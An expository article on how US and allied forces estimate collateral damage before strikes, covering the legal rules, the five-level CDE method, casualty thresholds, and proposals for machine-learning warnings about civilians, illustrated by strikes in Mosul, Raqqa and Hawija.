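# Machine-learning checks for civilian presence and blast radius before military strikes

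## What is weighed before a strike

A collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the harm a planned military strike may do to civilians and civilian property near the target. The United States and its NATO allies prepare such estimates for many air and artillery attacks. Staff study the target area, work out how far the weapon's effects will reach, and give the result to a commander, who decides whether to go ahead. They have mostly relied on video, maps, databases and tables of weapon effects.

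Machine learning can now do parts of the pre-strike assessment. In pre-screening, a trained model checks a proposed strike for civilians or predicts the damage before a person approves it. Its benefit depends on which part of the assessment the model improves and on whether the person approving the strike weighs the model's output or simply accepts it.

The commander weighs the estimate alongside intelligence, the law, the risk to the attacker's own troops and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when and how it may fire), according to Lane and Shiotani (2019) in *Opportunities to strengthen military policies and practices to reduce civilian harm*, a discussion paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

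### Four questions

Underneath the procedure, a commander needs answers to four questions:

1. Is this a military target?
2. Who and what is near it, or inside it?
3. What will the weapon do there?
4. Is the expected harm to civilians excessive, given what the attack should achieve?

The first three are questions of fact and prediction. Whether a building holds an arms store or a wall survives the blast does not depend on what anyone knew beforehand. The last is a value judgement. Two officers can agree on every number, including the expected deaths, and still disagree about whether to attack, and sensor data cannot settle that disagreement. Values also play a part in the factual questions, because somebody has to choose how sure to be before calling a house a command post, and that choice depends partly on values.

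*Guest Post*, law professor Gregory McNeal's summary of his research on American targeting for the website Lawfare, describes the steps the US military follows before a strike. Staff begin with positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a lawful military target, and no strike goes ahead without it. They then use data on blast, fragments and debris to map the area the strike could affect, and search it for civilians. If they find any, they look for ways to spare them. The commander weighs the remaining harm against the military gain only after these steps.

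McNeal gives the example of a building with three rooms. Planners may predict that a bomb will kill everyone in Rooms 1 and 2 and nobody in Room 3. They can then spare the people in Room 2 by picking a smaller bomb or setting it off in the corner of Room 1 farthest from Room 2. But if the fighters have moved to Room 3 and civilians have moved into Room 1, the strike kills civilians instead of the fighters, even though the blast prediction is correct.

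He reports that civilian casualties occurred in under 1% of planned US Central Command operations that followed the full procedure. Failed positive identification accounted for 70% of those cases and weapon malfunctions for 22%. A commander had knowingly accepted the harm as proportionate in only 8%. If these figures are right, better knowledge of who was in the building might have prevented many of these casualties, while a better forecast of blast would have prevented few.

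The "under 1%" figure is harder to trust, because it depends on the military finding out whom it has killed. RAND's *Civilian Casualties*, a summary of the research organisation's study of the battle for Raqqa in Syria, describes a night strike on a former school where US forces believed Islamic State was hiding weapons and fighters. Officials dismissed reports of civilian deaths because they saw no clear evidence of civilians in surveillance images of the rubble. Human Rights Watch staff went to the site, learned that families had taken refuge there, and listed 40 of the dead by name. RAND found the same pattern dozens of times. McNeal's numbers come from earlier operations, but any count based on officially confirmed harm will have the same weakness.

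### The three legal rules

Three rules of the law of armed conflict bear on these questions, all set out in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Distinction, in Article 48, requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only military targets. Proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions, in Article 57, require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

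By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, according to Wikipedia. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. Still, writers with military experience explain in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, that the main targeting rules also reflect customary law, which binds states outside the treaty. Under the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but states disagree about whether that presumption holds as a general rule.

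Proportionality depends on what the attacker knew or should have known before the strike about the likely harm, and on the gain the attacker reasonably expected. An attack may therefore be lawful even if it kills a family nobody could have foreseen. If planners expected an attack to kill far too many people, it is unlawful even if the building turns out to be empty. A machine's warning would presumably count as part of what the attacker knew once someone had received it.

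The same authors think precautions protect civilians more in practice than proportionality does, because proportionality compares "dissimilar values" that are hard to measure, while precautions are concrete acts. A commander can send a drone ahead to watch for civilians, or use a second one to look for people wandering into the area while the first guides the weapon. The law requires only "feasible" precautions, and the drone may be needed more urgently elsewhere. Governments can also set themselves a stricter standard than the law does. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" that no civilian would be killed or injured in counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities. Lawyers disagree about whether a human must make the proportionality judgement.

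### Days to plan, or minutes

How well anyone can answer the four questions depends heavily on how much time they have. Armed forces distinguish deliberate targeting, for targets they know about early enough to schedule, from dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up or become important during operations. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* puts the normal planning horizon for deliberate targeting at 72 to 96 hours.

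US Army Training and Doctrine Command (2017) found that processing and approving deliberate targets took as long as six to eight weeks in the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul. Dynamic targeting was the norm there, and RAND found that most of the airstrikes in Raqqa were dynamic too.

Planners who have days or weeks before a strike can make several checks that they couldn't make in minutes. Analysts can build a pattern of life, a record of who uses a place and when, and planners can then choose an hour when fewer people are there. Lane and Shiotani recommend a folder for each target, with a confidence grade for every piece of intelligence. They also describe NATO's vetting groups, where lawyers, engineers, intelligence staff and cultural advisers review a proposal before a decision board approves it, rejects it or sends it back for more work.

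When a target is fleeting, the Air Force follows the same steps but may have to finish them in minutes, doing several at once. Staff can still watch live video and check the no-strike list, a database of protected places such as schools and hospitals. A pilot, drone operator or controller on the ground can also make a quick "field" estimate of the damage. But there isn't time to watch a house for a week. Under NATO doctrine, hitting a time-sensitive target may mean accepting more risk.

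A crew can lose sight of a target after identifying it correctly. Lane and Shiotani note that a sensor may lose its view when the aircraft turns or the pilot has to evade fire, and that fighters in Mogadishu burned tyres to hide their movements behind smoke. The crew may then mistake someone else for the target, so the practice described in Just Security is to establish positive identification again after any break in observation.

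The two kinds of strike overlap. The Air Force gives the example of a fixed building that becomes a target only when a particular person, group or piece of equipment arrives. Planners may have studied the building for days, but they learn who is inside only at the last moment. Careful preparation also does little to account for transient civilians, people passing through whose presence nobody could have predicted when the estimate was made.

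Close combat leaves even less time. NATO has a separate category, combat engagement, for action so immediate that neither deliberate nor dynamic targeting is feasible. Lane and Shiotani point out that the American estimation method was not designed for such fighting, where troops rely mainly on training, orders and whatever they can see. Software that works in seconds looks most attractive in these conditions, but they also leave people with the least other evidence for catching its mistakes.

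### Learned models and their mistakes

A learned model is a program that developers build from a large number of examples, such as aerial photographs on which people have marked every person and vehicle. An automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers come close to the marked ones. The model tends to do well on new cases that resemble its examples, but it can fail badly on unfamiliar ones without any outward sign.

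Three kinds of machine-learning system matter for pre-screening. An image detector marks people, vehicles or buildings in a picture or video and gives each a score. It can help show who is near the target, but it detects only what the camera can see, so with an ordinary camera it would miss a family under a roof. A statistical estimator produces a number, such as how many people are probably in a block of flats of a given size at night, or how much of the building a given blast would destroy. Its estimates may be accurate across a thousand buildings but wrong for a particular one. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can search documents and might find an old report that a listed warehouse has since become a clinic. It can also miss the report or produce a statement that no document supports.

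None of these checks measures whether harm is excessive. A language model can write a fluent paragraph on the question, but that doesn't measure it either.

A missed detection occurs when civilians are present but the model reports none, and a false alarm occurs when it reports civilians who are not there. Developers can usually trade one error for the other by changing the score at which the model raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more civilians but produces more false alarms, and staff who see many false alarms may stop paying attention.

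The absence of a warning is hard to interpret because the chance that civilians are present anyway depends partly on how common they are at the sites being screened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector screens 1,000 proposed strikes and civilians are present at 100 of the sites. It flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 empty sites, so half of its 180 warnings are false. It does not flag the other 820 sites, but civilians are present at 10 of them, or about one in 80. In a crowded city where civilians are present at 500 of 1,000 sites, the same detector with the same error rates would miss 50 of those sites and correctly leave 450 empty ones unflagged. Civilians would then be present at one in ten unflagged sites.

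All of this assumes a model trained to detect civilians. If the model is trained to detect weapons or fighters, the harms of a false alarm and a missed detection are reversed, because a false alarm may mark a farmer carrying a tool as a target.

### Warning use and clearing use

A machine-learning check can be used to warn or to clear. In a warning use, the machine can only add a reason to pause or stop. Suppose an officer proposes a night strike on a warehouse and a detector scans the drone video first. If it marks two figures by the loading dock, the officer has to stop and look again. If it marks nothing, the proposal still goes through the same human checks as before. In a clearing use, the machine's output, or the absence of any, counts as a reason to go ahead. When the detector marks nothing, the officer records that no civilians are present, and the analyst who would have watched the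 video for another ten minutes moves on to the next target.

The same software can be used to warn that civilians are present or to clear a strike to go ahead, but its errors have different effects in each use. If it is used only to warn, a missed detection leaves civilians no worse off than they would be without the detector, while a false alarm delays the strike and may prevent it. A missed detection is more harmful when the software is used to clear strikes, because it removes a check that might have saved the civilians.

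That comparison holds only if people keep looking as carefully as they did before, and they may not. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite other evidence, or to stop looking when it reports nothing. An analyst who knows that a detector will scan the same video may look at it more briefly. If so, a detector meant to warn of civilians is in effect being used to clear strikes, though nobody decided that it should be. Time pressure makes this more likely, because responding to a warning takes minutes that a clearance would save.

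## The United States method for estimating collateral damage

American forces follow a written procedure to estimate collateral damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), instruction CJCSI 3160.01B, explains it step by step, leaving out only the tables of radii and population densities. The Pentagon first limited the instruction to official use and later released it.

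A newer edition has since replaced it. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites this edition as CJCSI 3160.01E, dated 31 July 2024. The series began with the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), which replaced separate 2007 documents on damage estimates and no-strike policy.

Little about the changes is public. The school, which trains the military's estimators, still teaches five levels of analysis under almost the same names, and its students still fill in a casualty worksheet. The main change officials have described is the removal of the casualty threshold. A Pentagon spokesman told the trade publication Defense Daily that US forces stopped using it in 2018. The details below come from the 2015 edition, and the military may also have revised other details since then.

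### Five questions

Staff have to answer five questions before an attack. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as chemical stores within the area the weapon would affect? Could a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, spare them and still achieve the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties would the attack probably cause? Would the harm be excessive, and does the decision belong with a more senior commander?

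Other staff answer the first question by identifying the target, and the analyst who prepares the estimate only checks that they have done so. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the question in 2015 to reflect this division of labour. The method therefore cannot catch a mistaken identification. If intelligence staff have wrongly labelled a family home as a command post, the analyst will treat the home as the target and measure the distance from it to its neighbours.

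The last question combines a legal judgement with an administrative one about whether to pass the decision up the chain of command. The casualty calculation helps only with the administrative judgement.

### The radius and the hazard area

At each of the first four levels, analysts check whether the nearest civilian building or gathering place lies within a collateral effects radius, the distance within which the risk to civilians exceeds a set limit. They measure the radius from the aimpoint or from the outline of the target, and the area it encloses is the collateral hazard area. If the building or gathering place lies at or beyond the radius, the estimate is "low" and the analysis normally ends. If it lies inside, the estimate is "high" and the analyst goes on to the next level, which assumes a more specific weapon or a more careful way of using it, and so usually a smaller radius.

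Suppose a house stands 80 metres from the aimpoint, and the radius is 200 metres at level 1, 150 at level 2, 100 at level 3 and 60 at level 4. (These numbers are invented.) The estimate is high at the first three levels and low at the fourth. The strike may then go forward, but only with the weapon, fuse and other restrictions that the analyst assumed at level 4. A high result at the earlier levels requires a closer look but doesn't forbid an attack.

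The radius includes an allowance for error, because a weapon may miss its aimpoint and the target's recorded position may be slightly wrong. For each kind of error, engineers calculate the radius of a circle that contains 90% of cases. They combine the two radii by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 3 and 4 metres, for example, would give a total of 5 metres. They also round the published radii up. Even so, a 90% allowance implies that roughly one weapon in ten will land farther out than planners allowed for, without any malfunction.

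### Levels 1 to 4

At level 1, analysts first outline the target, confirm that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it, and check whether it also serves civilians, as a power station might. They then draw a hazard area around the target, using a single radius wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. They search this area for homes, schools, clinics and other civilian objects, including any missing from the no-strike list. They also look for chemical or environmental hazards that an explosion could release. They must count even small buildings and can exclude only plainly uninhabitable structures, such as animal pens or buildings without a roof.

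The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this the most important and complex step in the method. Analysts at every later level work from the list of civilian objects they drew up here, so a clinic they overlook at level 1 is likely to stay overlooked. The images they search should be no more than 90 days old, though the force commander can extend that to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change. Images of that age may be good enough for finding buildings, but they are far too old to show who is inside, since families can move into an empty school in an afternoon. A model that scans fresh images or searches documents could probably help most at this step, because finding one more civilian object can change all the later results.

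Level 2 considers only guided weapons and uses the largest radius among them. At level 3, the analyst considers a particular warhead, fuse and means of delivery. At all three levels, a person standing unprotected on open ground beyond the radius, in a summer-weight uniform, should have less than a 10% chance of a serious wound, meaning one that needs treatment at a medical facility.

McNeal writes in *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* that these steps are meant to keep the probability of collateral damage from any planned operation below 10%. This description is looser than the official definition, which applies the limit to each person at a given distance, however many people are there. Hypothetically, if twenty people stood just outside the radius and each faced a 9% risk, about two of them would be seriously wounded on average, and the estimate would still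 be low.

Level 4 is designed for civilians who are indoors. Analysts assume that the weapon will normally go off underground or inside the target building, where soil or walls absorb the fragments. The main remaining danger is blast, which can bring a nearby building down on its occupants. The limit is therefore that blast should cause less than 1% "fractional structural damage" to nearby buildings. Elsewhere in the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a less than 1% probability of such damage, so it is unclear whether the tables limit the amount of damage or its probability.

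The level 4 radius also depends on how the neighbouring buildings are constructed. Identifying the type of construction takes time and a lot of intelligence, and analysts who can't identify it use an average value for an unknown type of structure. Some researchers have tried to predict blast damage with learned models instead. Any replacement would have to account for flying debris. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recognise debris as a significant hazard in practice, but nobody had characterised its effects when they wrote.

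Much of the work at levels 3 and 4 is mitigation, which means finding a way to hit the target while sparing the people and buildings around it. The instruction covers five general techniques: delaying the fuse so that the weapon bursts underground or inside the target, setting it to burst in the air, choosing the direction of attack, taking account of walls or trees that shield civilians, and moving the aimpoint.

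Most of these ways to reduce collateral damage have drawbacks. A burst in the air does less harm to buildings but more to people outdoors, while a buried explosion contains the fragments but throws up debris from the crater. Moving the aimpoint may leave the target standing. The best choice for civilians depends on whether they are indoors or outdoors when the strike happens, which staff often don't know. Each added restriction can also make the mission more likely to fail or put the attacking force in more danger.

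### Counting casualties at level 5

Staff reach level 5 when the earlier levels have failed to give a low result. They also have to go there if the target serves both military and civilian purposes, if it holds human shields who did not choose to be there, or if the attack might release toxic material or cause a flood that they cannot prevent. They now estimate how many civilians the attack would kill or injure. For each building or outdoor site, the formula is:

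**casualties = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor**

Analysts calculate the affected area by multiplying the building's length, width, number of floors, and the share of the building that lies in the hazard area. They estimate that share by eye, to the nearest 5%.

The number of people per 1,000 square feet comes from a regional table produced by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The table gives densities by type of place, such as slum housing, a school, a hospital or a warehouse, with separate values for day, night and special events such as religious holidays.

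The casualty factor is the fraction of people in the affected area who are likely to become casualties. It is either 1.0, for outdoor sites and buildings with any part in the inner half of the radius, or 0.25, for buildings that extend into only the outer half.

In an invented example, an attack would affect an office and a house. The office has 10,000 square feet on two floors, and 30% of it lies in the outer half of the radius, which gives 3,000 affected square feet. The house has 1,200 square feet, all of it in the inner half.

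| Building | Affected sq ft | People per 1,000 sq ft (day / night) | Factor | Casualties by day | Casualties by night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 3,000 | 4 / 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 0.375 |
| House | 1,200 | 2 / 6 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Total | | | | 5.4, rounded up to 6 | 7.575, rounded up to 8 |

If the casualty threshold is 6, the daytime total just meets it and the night total exceeds it, so the estimate is "5 low" with the restriction "day attack only".

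At levels 1 to 4, a "low" rating means, in most cases, that analysts know of no civilian object inside the hazard area. At level 5, it means that the forecast is no higher than the threshold, which in this example is six people killed or hurt. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders that they accept a significant risk of collateral damage with any target that reaches level 5, whether it is rated low or high.

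Suppose an analyst discovers that the office is really a school, with 30 people per 1,000 square feet by day and none at night. The weapon and distances stay the same, but the daytime total becomes 22.5 plus 2.4, which rounds up to 25, more than four times the earlier forecast. The night total is 7.2, which rounds up to 8. Both totals exceed 6, so the estimate is "5 high" and the strike must go to higher approval.

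The result is also sensitive to where buildings are on the map. If a corner of the original office reached into the inner half of the radius, its factor would increase from 0.25 to 1.0, raising the daytime total from 6 to 15. Ten people walking past in the street would not change any of these totals.

The density table gives typical occupancy for each type of building, which can be wrong in wartime. A school that would be empty at night in peacetime may be full of displaced families, as the former school near Raqqa was. Analysts may replace the table's value with better information, such as a pattern of life, but the refined estimate is valid only while somebody keeps that information up to date.

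The underlying data can also be poor. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 Iraq war and later advised the Dutch peace organisation PAX, told Defense Daily that his team had used old census figures, which biased the results. He has since worked on tools that would use mobile phone data to show when people are in an area. Machine-learning estimates of occupancy have a similar purpose.

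The count can also leave out people inside the target itself. The worksheet has a row for the target only if staff have classed it as dual-use (serving both military and civilian purposes). They then treat everyone in it as a civilian unless intelligence shows otherwise. If they have classed the building as purely military, the formula excludes its occupants, so the estimate would omit a family hiding in a supposed arms store unless somebody had noticed them. Staff add any involuntary human shields they know about, but not voluntary ones, because the United States regards volunteers as taking part in the fighting.

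Software can do these calculations faster, but it doesn't correct a wrong label or an out-of-date population density. A 2019 US Air Force document described one program, DCiDE, as mandatory for analysing collateral damage from bombs and similar weapons. US Central Command told Defense Daily that such tools need direct input from trained analysts and that the method itself is not an algorithm. Students at the Joint Targeting School can take the practical exam with a calculator, and the lesson on automated tools comes after the exams.

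### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list what the method leaves out. It does not count transient civilians, such as people in passing cars, unless staff can predict their presence with reasonable certainty. A crowd at a football match would count if planners knew about the match. The method also excludes secondary explosions, which happen when a strike sets off ammunition or fuel, because nobody can predict them consistently. It assumes that weapons will not malfunction or have unexpected delivery errors.

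The standard radii also assume soft soil and rolling terrain, and on flat open ground the true hazard can reach significantly farther. Staff don't have to follow the method for tank guns, machine guns and most aircraft cannon. Aircrews and ground controllers usually give their quick "field" estimates by voice, normally without level 4. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that can increase the risk.

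A US strike in West Mosul on 17 March 2017 involved several of these gaps. An aircraft bombed a building from which two snipers threatened Iraqi troops within 65 metres. According to the Pentagon's investigation, as reported by Defense Daily, the bomb killed the snipers but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Brigadier General John Richardson, who had authority over the strike, did not know the civilians were there. He told investigators that planners had made no informal estimate just before the attack, because the threat was immediate and the pattern of life suggested civilians were unlikely to be inside.

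The bomb had a delayed fuse, which lets a bomb burst inside a building. This can protect people next door, but not people in the building. Even a full estimate would have left out the planted explosives, and it would have counted the people inside only if someone had known they were there.

The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, concluded that Richardson would have refused the strike had he known how many civilians were present. John Emery, who has written about the ethics of these estimates, told Defense Daily that the military had been negligent in skipping a proper estimate and assuming away a high probability of civilian casualties that its own earlier assessment had recognised.

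### How accurate the estimates are

In a footnote to the first of the five questions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. This is consistent with McNeal's count, in which failed identification and weapon malfunctions together caused 92% of the incidents. Refining the radius or the casualty formula would not have removed those causes, because analysts take the identification as given and the method excludes malfunctions.

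He based the study on interviews, training materials and official papers, some of which came out through lawsuits or leaks. The figures cover only planned operations in which staff followed the whole procedure, and he acknowledges that combat often makes that impossible. They therefore don't show how often hurried strikes harm civilians.

The other 8% of McNeal's cases were deliberate decisions to accept the harm, so the breakdown has no separate category for strikes that hit the right building and kill civilians nobody knew were inside. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, described such deaths to Defense Daily as a "systematic problem" with strikes on buildings. McNeal may have counted these cases as failures of identification, or the military may never have recorded them.

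Lewis's broader complaint was that nobody had tested the forecasts against results. The 2010 study called for such a test, and a 2018 study that he also co-wrote found that the estimation process had "never been calibrated with real world data". The radii draw on weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models, but none of these show whether strikes forecast to cause six casualties tend to cause two or twenty. Lewis pointed out that commanders could safely have more freedom where the forecasts are too high, but that civilians are in more danger than anyone realises where they are too low.

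Pentagon spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that so many things affect civilian casualties that it was generally impractical to isolate how much one tool reduces them. Lewis strongly disagreed. Howard's point has some force for estimating how many lives a tool has saved, because that requires guessing what would have happened without it. Checking a forecast is easier because it requires only the predicted number of casualties and a reliable count from the same strike.

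Deaths from airstrikes are hard to count reliably. Garlasco said that US forces no longer carried out the ground investigations they had made in Afghanistan until 2015, so nobody compared expected deaths with actual ones. He had investigated airstrikes in dangerous areas for the United Nations and thought the Pentagon could do the same. Without records from such investigations, developers who wanted to replace the casualty formula with a learned model would have little data to train it on and no good way to show that it was better.

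### The casualty threshold

Under the 2015 edition, a strike forecast to exceed the casualty threshold went to the Secretary of Defense or the President for a decision, unless they had delegated it. The threshold determined who decided and did not replace the legal test. An attack that would probably hurt two civilians can be excessive if the target matters little, while a very important target can make an attack above the threshold lawful.

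Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that the idea of a preset limit on civilian casualties went back to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. He headed a unit that operated Predator drones, and one of them had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar outside his house in Kandahar. Gersten believed that the four people around Omar were bodyguards, but a military lawyer objected that nobody could prove it, and Omar drove away. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on limits. If the limit was six and there were four possible civilians, a commander could then go ahead with the strike and the lawyers would have to drop their objections.

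On that account, the threshold was used from the start to clear strikes, much as a machine's output can be, as well as to refer hard cases up the chain of command.

The threshold varied widely between wars and targets, and was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. McNeal reports that in Iraq around 2005, planned strikes with a forecast of 30 or more civilian casualties needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or above. In Afghanistan around 2010, a forecast of one casualty required the same approval, though some reports suggested that the head of Central Command later received authority to approve such strikes. During much of the Obama administration, the threshold for most targets was zero, but Gersten said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden.

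Gersten also described how the rule worked in the campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and 2016. When he needed to exceed the threshold, he telephoned his superiors, sometimes waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command. Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". This suggests that the need for higher approval rarely changed the outcome once Gersten had decided to ask for it. We can't tell from his account how many strikes officers redesigned or dropped to avoid asking.

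The Pentagon stopped using the thresholds in 2018 because, Howard told Defense Daily, it did not find them "either effective or useful". Some former officers had opposed them for other reasons. David Deptula, a retired general who directed the air operations centre in 2001, argued that a threshold of zero went far beyond what the law requires, prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Gersten thought no fixed number could account for the confusion and speed of combat.

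Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the thresholds because they forced commanders to discuss how much civilian harm was acceptable in a campaign. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that civilians fare better when the threshold is lower. Defense Daily's article includes no figures for this. Campaigns with low thresholds may also differ in other ways, such as how much of the fighting takes place in cities, so the threshold may not fully explain the difference. Woods added that he would have worried less about the removal of the thresholds if the military had a sound way of learning from its mistakes.

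Although Garlasco also works on civilian protection, he thought the thresholds had served little purpose. He argued that comparing a forecast with a fixed number is pointless if nobody can trust the forecast. He preferred a wider effort to reduce civilian harm, from training and planning through to investigations and payments to victims. His objection is persuasive against treating a low forecast as permission to attack, but weaker against consulting someone senior when the forecast is high, because even a rough forecast of 25 casualties is a good reason to do so.

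The Joint Targeting School still teaches casualty analysis as level 5 of the method. Its published syllabus gives no number of estimated casualties at which a strike needs approval from a higher authority.

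## A proposal for machine warnings about civilians, tested against three past strikes

Larry Lewis, who complained that nobody had tested American damage forecasts against results, works at CNA, a non-profit research organisation that runs a research centre for the US Navy. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) propose a way to catch some of the errors in those forecasts before a strike. Software would detect signs of civilians whom planners or crews have overlooked and alert someone who can still stop the attack.

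International debate about military AI had mostly been about whether it could tell civilians from fighters. Lewis and Ilachinski argue that the duty to take precautions also requires governments to ask how AI could protect civilians. To answer that question, they first had to work out how civilians come to harm.

### How civilians come to harm

CNA developed its method by studying friendly fire. Analysts reconstructed each incident from investigation reports, combat system data and news coverage, then looked for recurring causes. In one case from Iraq, a pilot had connected information about an enemy with a place that actually held civilians and friendly troops. CNA later used the same method to study civilian harm in Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria, Somalia and Yemen.

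The collection had reached about 2,000 incidents by 2022. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, a leaflet from the following year, sorts "over 2000" incidents into 12 pathways and reports that every incident followed at least one of them. The pathways belong to five broader types:

| Type of harm | What happens |
|---|---|
| Misperception | Civilians look or behave like fighters, and the force attacks them |
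| Misassociation | Information about a real target becomes attached to civilians |
| Expected harm | The commander foresees civilian casualties and accepts them |
| Unexpected presence | The force does not know that civilians are in or near the target |
| Unexpected effects | The weapon misses, does more damage than planned or sets off another explosion |

The first two are forms of misidentification, and the other three are forms of collateral damage. CNA found that in about half the civilian casualty incidents in Afghanistan, US forces had mistaken a group of civilians for a genuine target. The forces had assumed that civilians died because they were near genuine targets. That helps to explain why their precautions introduced between 2006 and 2008 did not stop the number of incidents from rising.

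Lewis and Ilachinski found that in most cases of collateral damage, nobody had anticipated the harm. McNeal's figures are consistent with this, but CNA's scheme also has a category for unseen families inside a correctly identified building, which McNeal's breakdown lacked.

The collection contains only incidents in which somebody recorded harm, so designers can use it to see which warnings might have been useful, but not how often those warnings would have interrupted harmless strikes. It also depends heavily on military records, which leave out deaths that nobody confirmed.

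CNA's own work shows why safeguards that seem sensible need testing. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots at checkpoints after a few shots hurt civilians. Analysts later found that this had increased civilian harm overall, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn approaching drivers.

### Four warnings

Lewis and Ilachinski think AI suits narrow, well-defined tasks, so they don't expect it to redesign an operation or find a different way to achieve a commander's aim. They match 33 kinds of AI application to nine ways of reducing harm, and recommend starting with four functions.

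An alert for transient civilians would use live video of the target area. A detector would mark people and vehicles, and the software would alert the crew to any they didn't already know about. Lewis and Ilachinski list people and vehicles entering the area unnoticed among the leading causes of harm in recent US operations. Drone crews often zoom in just before firing, which is when they are least likely to notice someone approaching. By the time the person appears on the screen, it may be too late to abort the attack or steer the weapon away. Some crews in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding to fire.

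The transient alert fails if a roof hides the person, if the camera points elsewhere or if the warning comes too late to act on. It also cannot establish that a person is a civilian. It might be especially useful before a second strike on the same place. CNA found that such strikes had hit people rushing to help the wounded, because the damage estimate for the second attack was inadequate.

Change detection compares the imagery that planners used for the damage estimate with imagery taken shortly before the strike, and marks differences such as extra vehicles beside a building. The strike may come days or weeks after the estimate, and Lewis and Ilachinski knew of no standard tool for checking what had changed in between.

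Many differences between two images are irrelevant. Shadows move, the camera angle changes, and in a city under bombardment almost every street looks different after a week. Families who walk to a shelter and stay indoors may leave no visible sign. The comparison also misses people who were already hidden in the building when a drone or satellite took the first image. In a hurried strike, there may be no suitable earlier image.

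A swap alert is meant to catch a surveillance crew that starts by following the right vehicle and ends up following the wrong one. Software compares the vehicle now in view with earlier images and other intelligence about the target, and warns if they no longer seem to match. It can fail when two cars of the same make and colour pass behind a building. It may also miss a confused handover, in which one operator describes a house and another picks out a different one. Most importantly, it does not check the original identification, so if the crew has followed the wrong car from the start, the software will find no change and give no warning.

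Lewis and Ilachinski consider the symbol detector the most straightforward of their proposals. It searches an image for protective signs, such as a red cross or red crescent, and alerts the operator or more senior staff. They report that Australian forces had already shown in field experiments that it was useful.

Crews sometimes miss these signs because they are concentrating on a threat. CNA adds that modern battlefield sensors often work in infrared, where coloured signs are harder to see, and that would also make them harder for software to detect in the same infrared image. Signs also fade or get damaged, and a school full of displaced families may never have had one. Even a correctly detected sign does not prove that a building is protected, because a hospital can lose its legal protection and fighters can misuse its symbol.

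Lewis and Ilachinski present all four as ways to warn people of something they have missed. The benefit depends on what happens after the alert. They describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were laying a bomb. The crew had no urgent need to fire, so they moved to get a better view and saw that the two were children. An alert could prompt this kind of second look, and Lewis and Ilachinski suggest software might even pause an attack automatically. A pause would be much riskier if troops were under fire.

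### Hawija, June 2015

On the night of 2–3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the Iraqi city of Hawija. The bombs set off explosives stored there, and the blast wrecked the surrounding neighbourhood. The US military investigation, summarised in *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), counted 136 buildings destroyed and 127 severely damaged.

The Dutch government says at least 70 civilians died. Researchers from PAX, Utrecht University and the Iraqi organisation Al-Ghad counted at least 85, and thought 500 or more people might have been injured, according to The Intercept (2022).

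Planners had expected the weapons to affect only one civilian structure, a shed. In emails that The Intercept found among released military documents, the chief of targets at US Central Command wrote that his staff had spent hours reworking the attack to make the estimate "executable". He called the result "perfectly accurate" because the method does not count secondary explosions, and under the method's rules he was right. The attack also had to meet a standard of zero civilian casualties, which Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), the report of a Dutch commission of inquiry, lists among the coalition's targeting procedures.

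The chief of targets argued that nobody could have predicted such a large explosion. Sarah Holewinski Yager, the former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told The Intercept that planners could at least have known that there were explosives and roughly how big a blast they might cause. A Dutch foreign ministry email from June 2015 gave an estimate of more than 18,000 kilograms of explosives. The planners may not have had that figure before the attack, but they knew they were bombing an active bomb factory and weapons store.

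According to Airwars, a 2016 investigation by the Dutch Defence Ministry found that the Dutch officer who could veto the mission knew the damage might exceed the estimate. The commission of inquiry led by former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager also found that the Netherlands had known of the risks, according to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). The defence minister accepted all the commission's recommendations in March 2025. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* singles out intelligence sharing between allies as an area for improvement.

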